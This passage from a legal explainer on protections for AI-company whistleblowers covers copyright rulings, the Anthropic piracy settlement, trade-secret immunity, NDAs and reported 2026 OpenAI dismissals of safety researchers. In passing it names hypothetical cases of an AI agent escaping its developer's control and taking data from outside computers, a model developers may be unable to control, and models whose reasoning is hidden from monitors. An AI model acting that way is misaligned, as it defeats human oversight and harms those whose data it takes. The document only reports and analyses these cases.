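On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first appeals court to rule on AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service. ROSS could have used the decisions themselves, which are free, and its tool did the same job as Westlaw. But the tool only retrieved existing passages, and the court distinguished the case from those about models that write new text, as National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate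 Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending.

The courts also disagree about whether lost licence fees count against a developer. The Philadelphia court counted the loss of a potential licensing market against ROSS. Both California judges in the book cases had refused to count it, according to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), partly because every unlicensed use would then look harmful. The appeals court that covers California has not ruled on the question.

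An employee's claim therefore depends on how the company got the works. If she reports that it trained on books it had bought, the company can cite two local rulings against her, although *Kadrey* leaves room for a reasonable belief that the copying was unlawful. Her claim is much stronger if she reports that the company downloaded the works from a pirate site.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each work before fees and costs, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement releases claims about conduct up to 25 August 2025, but not claims about what the models produce. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. An employee who discovered that the company had downloaded more pirated books in 2026 would be reporting a new violation, and the size of the settlement would help her argue that investors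 should have been told about the downloads.

The Copyright Act has no anti-retaliation protection and no award programme. The settlement money goes to authors and publishers, and an employee who had exposed the downloads would have received none of it. Copyright owners do most of the enforcement, but section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who contacts one, such as a novelist whose books the company has copied. The employee could instead tell a manager or the FBI, which can investigate wilful infringement for profit as a crime.

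### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, the best-known insider to accuse a frontier AI company of copyright infringement, worked at OpenAI for almost four years and helped gather and organise the web data that the company used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024. That October he told *The New York Times* that OpenAI had broken copyright law, and he published an essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, setting out his reasons.

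Balaji concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favour ChatGPT. His main argument was that ChatGPT harmed the market for the works it was trained on. He cited research that visits to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. He also argued that, because OpenAI was paying some publishers for their data, it deprived others of income when it used theirs without a licence. He conceded that models seldom reproduce a source closely, but argued from information theory that ChatGPT's answers still draw heavily on its training data. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected this.

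When he spoke, no American court had decided whether training a chatbot was fair use, so it would have been hard to call his belief unreasonable. A licensing argument like his succeeded against ROSS two years later, after the two California judges had rejected a similar one.

Section 1102.5 still wouldn't have protected an interview with a newspaper. He had already resigned, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss him for it, and his main risk was a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality. The essay gave OpenAI little to sue over because it relied on published research and legal reasoning. By the time he left, OpenAI had also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. An employee who gave a reporter internal records of the training data would have taken a much greater risk.

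On 18 November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, named Balaji in a court filing as someone who might hold relevant documents. He died later that month, before he could testify.

### Evidence in private lawsuits

A private lawsuit can reveal facts that no employee is willing to volunteer. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, and an NDA doesn't excuse a witness from answering under a court order. Many details of Anthropic's downloads became public through Alsup's ruling. In the suit against Meta, the court unsealed messages in which an engineer wrote in 2023 that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right. An employee who puts an objection in writing may create evidence that reaches a judge years later, even if she never becomes a whistleblower.

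Copyright suits can produce records of how people use a model. In late 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the newspapers and authors suing it. Some might contain dangerous answers, but the plaintiffs' lawyers are looking for copied text, and court orders usually let them use confidential material only for the case. If they found a conversation about making a pathogen, they would probably need the court's permission to send it to a biosecurity agency. Biological safety test results are unlikely to come out this way because they have nothing to do with copyright.

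A current employee who gives evidence also needs protection from retaliation at work. Section 1102.5, as quoted by Shouse Law Group, covers testimony before a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". The employee could argue that a court hearing a private lawsuit is such a body, but her claim would be safer if she had already reported the violation to a manager or an agency.

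### Data violations in the six cases

Privacy law helps the employee most in case C, where a foreign state could steal the model weights. Under laws such as New York's SHIELD Act, she can report weak security if it exposes customers' data as well as the weights.

She may also be able to argue that the weights contain personal information. Since 2025, the California privacy act has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. If the model can reproduce private details from customers' chats, the duty of reasonable security arguably covers the weights. The company would answer that this duty uses a narrower definition from another statute, which mostly covers details such as medical records and identity numbers. No court is known to have decided this, but the argument gives her a violation to report, which export-control law usually doesn't.

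In case D, whether the employee has a privacy violation to report depends on what the AI agent took from the outside organisation's computers. The privacy act defines collecting to include accessing personal information by any means, and a regulator can seek the lower fine without proving intent. If the agent copied Californians' records, the developer may therefore have collected them without notice. The developer could reply that it didn't control the collection because it had lost control of the agent, though that would be embarrassing to argue in public. If the agent took only source code or test answers, the employee has nothing to report under privacy law.

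The false claim in case B, that a model passed its safety tests, does not by itself violate privacy or copyright law. An employee might have more to report if the claim concerned training data. Some developers try to make models safer by removing dangerous biology papers from the training data. Pirate libraries hold scientific papers as well as books, so a list of downloaded files could show both that the company infringed copyright and that it trained on papers it claimed to have removed. In case E, the skipped test matters under these laws only if it checked how the company protects personal information, such as a test required by an FTC order.

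An employee who uses one of these routes should include only the safety evidence needed to show the data violation. If she attaches an unrelated biology evaluation to a privacy complaint, the company can say that it punished her for disclosing the evaluation.

Privacy and copyright law does not cover the dangers in cases A and F. In case A, the model gives help toward a biological weapon, even if the company licensed every document in the training set and protected every customer's chats. In case F, the signs that developers may be unable to control the model could appear in a test that involves no personal information or copied work. An employee in either case might find and report an unrelated data violation, and a regulator might fine the company or even order it to delete the model. But finding such a violation would depend on luck, and the regulator could close its case without learning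 about the danger.

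## What an employee may disclose, and to whom, under confidentiality agreements

Whichever law an employee relies on, her report will usually contain information covered by her NDA. Trade-secret law protects much of it even without a contract. If she discloses too much, or sends it to the wrong person, the company may be able to sue her even if the violation she reported was real.

### What is secret in a safety report

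In case A, the company releases a model that gives substantial help toward a biological weapon and does not disclose the test. A convincing report would include the testers' questions, the model's answers and the scoring method. These are probably trade secrets, because a competitor could use them to improve its own tests or models. Details of the model's design almost certainly are too. The fact that the model failed is less clearly a trade secret. A trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and publishing the failure would hurt the company by embarrassing it, not by helping competitors.

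Internal messages, such as a manager's instruction to release a model despite safety concerns, are seldom trade secrets unless they describe technology. An NDA can still cover them, because these contracts often define confidential information to include nearly everything an employee learns at work. An employee who discloses both a test and such messages may therefore face a trade-secret claim over the test and a contract claim over the messages, and a defence to one may not work against the other.

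### Immunity for telling an official or a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or, "either directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official. Their only purpose must be to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law". Both phrases are quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). An employee may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The Act doesn't list foreign officials, so the immunity doesn't cover a report to the European Union's AI regulators or Britain's AI Security Institute.

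"Suspected" seems to set a lower standard than the reasonable belief that most retaliation laws require, but the employee must still suspect a violation. In case A, she could suspect that the company left the result out of the summary that California's SB 53 requires. If the company complied with SB 53 and she knows of no other law it broke, her report probably falls outside the immunity. Case F, the model that its developers may be unable to control, is even harder to fit within the immunity. In both cases, she could show a lawyer the evidence to find out whether her suspicion is right. An employee who thinks a release was legal but reckless has a weak claim to the immunity even for that conversation.

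Courts have not made the immunity easy to use. *Federal court rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act whistleblower immunity defense* (2016) describes a suit by the insurer Unum against an employee named Loftus, who took company documents and said he had given them to his lawyer to report a violation. A federal judge in Massachusetts treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus had to prove, refused to dismiss the suit at the outset, and ordered him to return the documents. CLS Blue Sky Blog criticised the decision, calling the case a "straightforward application" of the immunity.

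In 2018, a Pennsylvania court threw out the drug company Lannett's trade-secret claim over documents an employee had given her lawyer. She had already sued Lannett, and *Defend Trade Secrets Act first claim tossed based on whistleblower immunity* (2018) suggests that the immunity is easier to invoke after suing. Troutman's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, a guide for employers, compares her case with three in which the company sued first. All three companies worded their complaints carefully enough to get past the immunity defence at the start of the case. One of them, Argos, alleged that much of what its employee took was unrelated to the wrongdoing he reported, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act update court addresses immunity defense*. An employee can more easily justify taking one model evaluation and the messages about it than copying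 a whole drive.

The act has three other provisions that affect her:

- If she sues her employer for retaliating against her for reporting a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under seal, according to the text on GovInfo.
- Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information. An employer that fails to do so can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. This also applies to contractors and consultants.
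- The immunity doesn't excuse her for opening files that she had no right to open.

The company can still sue her for breaking her NDA, because the immunity applies only to trade-secret claims.

### When an NDA can't stop a report

Several laws override NDAs for particular reports. Rule 21F-17 does this for reports to the SEC, and section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code bans policies that stop employees from reporting violations to any government agency. For the safety staff it covers, SB 53 goes further by forbidding contracts that prevent them from telling a manager, a federal authority or the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to identify a violation, which makes SB 53 the best protection against an NDA in cases A and F. The company could still bring a trade-secret claim, but it would have to argue that a disclosure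 expressly allowed by state law was wrongful.

Since 2022, another California law, the Silenced No More Act, has restricted contracts that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it doesn't limit whom they may tell. Companies may still protect their trade secrets. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, so a court might not treat a company's false claim to customers as an act "in the workplace".

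Where no statute applies, a court can refuse to enforce a contract if enforcement would harm public policy more than it would serve the parties' legitimate interests. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Boston refused to enforce settlement terms that barred employees from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The federal appeals court that covers California was more cautious in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso had copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files after learning that she would lose her job, and later sued under the False Claims Act. The court saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but didn't decide whether to adopt one, because she couldn't justify taking so much. It upheld the judgment against her for breach of contract.

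An employee in case A could ask a court to hold that protecting the public from an epidemic outweighs her NDA. Most successful whistleblowers have asked for less, since they were usually reporting unlawful conduct to the government.

### Who may receive the report

The table assumes that the report meets each law's conditions on its subject, and that the employee suspects a violation.

| Recipient | Main laws against retaliation | Trade-secret immunity |
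|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5, False Claims Act | No, but seldom needed |
| Government agency | Section 1102.5; Sarbanes-Oxley (federal agencies); Dodd-Frank (SEC) | Yes |
| Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley, government-contractor laws | Probably |
| Lawyer | None that lists lawyers generally | Yes |
| Journalist or the public | Labour law, for working conditions | No |
| Outside safety organisation | None that lists such groups | No |

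The safest first recipient is usually a supervisor who already has access to the evidence. An employee who sends secret design details to a manager on another project may break the company's internal rules. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that a company can easily guess that the person who complained internally is the one who later reported outside the company, and that some companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. Reporting anonymously makes an employee harder to identify, but it also makes retaliation harder to prove, because she must usually show that the company knew or suspected she made the report.

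An employee who writes to an agency should mark the report confidential and name the law she suspects the company of breaking. Federal law makes it a crime for an official to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, which also gives the company some protection. Employees of government contractors need to choose more carefully whom they tell, because their statutes protect only reports to certain officials.

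The immunity probably covers an employee who speaks in confidence to a member of Congress, because the member is a federal official. But Congress does not reliably keep information secret. The OpenAI whistleblowers' 2024 letter to the SEC reached *The Washington Post* through a source in Congress. It is also unclear whether Congress counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5, although that section protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

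An employee can avoid some of these problems by first telling a lawyer, who can help her choose what to send and to whom. Astral Codex Ten recommends Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal advice to technology workers. She should check that the person receiving her documents is a lawyer, because the immunity doesn't cover sending them to just anyone at a nonprofit. Section 1102.5 doesn't list lawyers as recipients, but it forbids companies from punishing an employee because they believe she "may disclose" a violation to an agency. That could protect her if the company fired her for hiring a whistleblower lawyer.

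Going to a journalist is much riskier. Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, gave CBS an interview in 1995 about the dangers of cigarettes. CBS held it back for months because its lawyers feared the company would sue the network for inducing him to break his NDA. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and dropped the case only as part of a settlement with the states in 1997. The product he warned about was legal, as the model in case A may be.

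An employee can still speak publicly without revealing anything confidential. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning that some AI researchers thought their work had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Giving an opinion like that doesn't require disclosing test results or design details, but it is less useful to a regulator, who would need the evidence to act.

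### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Outside safety organisations often understand a dangerous capability better than any government office does. No major whistleblower statute lists these organisations as recipients of protected disclosures, and three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with such organisations.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three wanted developers to preserve the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out, which people can read to catch misbehaviour. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September the news site The Information reported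 that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI suspected three researchers of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

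OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. The statement did not identify the sensitive information. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

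The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that investigation. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it at once.

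Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord two days before the dismissals, committing the company to work with an outside evaluator. Its three writers help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral. But OpenAI has published little evidence for its account, and the disappearing messages may make it hard for either side to prove what the researchers told Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

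On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), they asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Such a promise would help staff only if it specified which information and recipients it covered.

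### What the law could have done for them

METR and Redwood are neither government officials nor lawyers, so the trade-secret immunity would not have covered secrets the researchers gave them. An employee might argue that she was reporting "indirectly" to an official through a safety group, but she would need evidence that she meant the group to pass the information on. If the researchers shared no secrets, as they say, they didn't need the immunity. The company's permission to talk to outsiders would not have protected their jobs either, because an at-will employer can dismiss someone for doing authorised work.

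Their best claim would concern what they said inside the company. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access, and Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. Section 1102.5 can cover internal complaints, and some of these came within 90 days of the dismissals, so California's presumption of retaliation might apply. But they would have difficulty identifying a reportable violation, because no law forbids a company from building a model whose reasoning people can't read. SB 53 could protect a safety researcher without a violation, but he would have to show that a design still under discussion posed a specific and substantial danger.

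An employee of a public company who spoke to an evaluator could also argue that Sarbanes-Oxley protected the disclosure. The law covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. If a company hired METR to investigate an incident, an employee who told METR that the company was deceiving investors could claim that METR met this description. No court is known to have decided whether an AI evaluator does.

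Since the dismissals, OpenAI has set up an authorised channel. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The channel therefore doesn't suit an employee who wants to reveal a problem without her managers knowing.

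### Speaking together about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It can protect them when they talk to journalists or other outsiders, which most whistleblower laws don't. But it excludes supervisors, and employees can lose its protection by disclosing real trade secrets. Employees have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act.

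Danger to the public is usually not a working condition under the National Labor Relations Act. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, finding that they were worried about the patients and not their own working conditions. AI staff who jointly warn that a model could cause an epidemic would have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety demands are also about the workplace, including staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on AI systems that could automate researchers' jobs. That argument is fairly strong for staffing and jobs, but a demand to delay a biologically dangerous model has much less to do with working conditions.

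Korbak has called for clear rules on how employees may talk to auditors. Colleagues who made that demand together would have a good claim to protection, because the rules would determine what the company could punish them for. The three researchers' campaign to keep models' reasoning readable looks more like a dispute about product design.

### The case for secrecy

OpenAI has reason to fear theft. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. The charge is unproven. Some employees had warned managers since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that foreign governments could access the company's code too easily, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage. Their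 complaint was the one in case C, and a company that acted on it would have to restrict what its staff could see and share.

A leak can also cause the harm the leaker fears. If The Information's report on Astra was right, competitors learned from it that a model could become more powerful by revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but worried about an industry-wide race toward models that people can't monitor. Anthropic now tells its staff to share information with METR but withhold model architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high.

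Transcripts of biological tests are more directly dangerous because they may contain instructions that would help a reader make a weapon. An employee in case A doesn't need to include them in her first report. She can tell the agency what the test measured, when the model failed, who knew and what the company published, and offer the transcripts to an official who can store them securely. A company has a much weaker justification for keeping the failure itself secret from that official.
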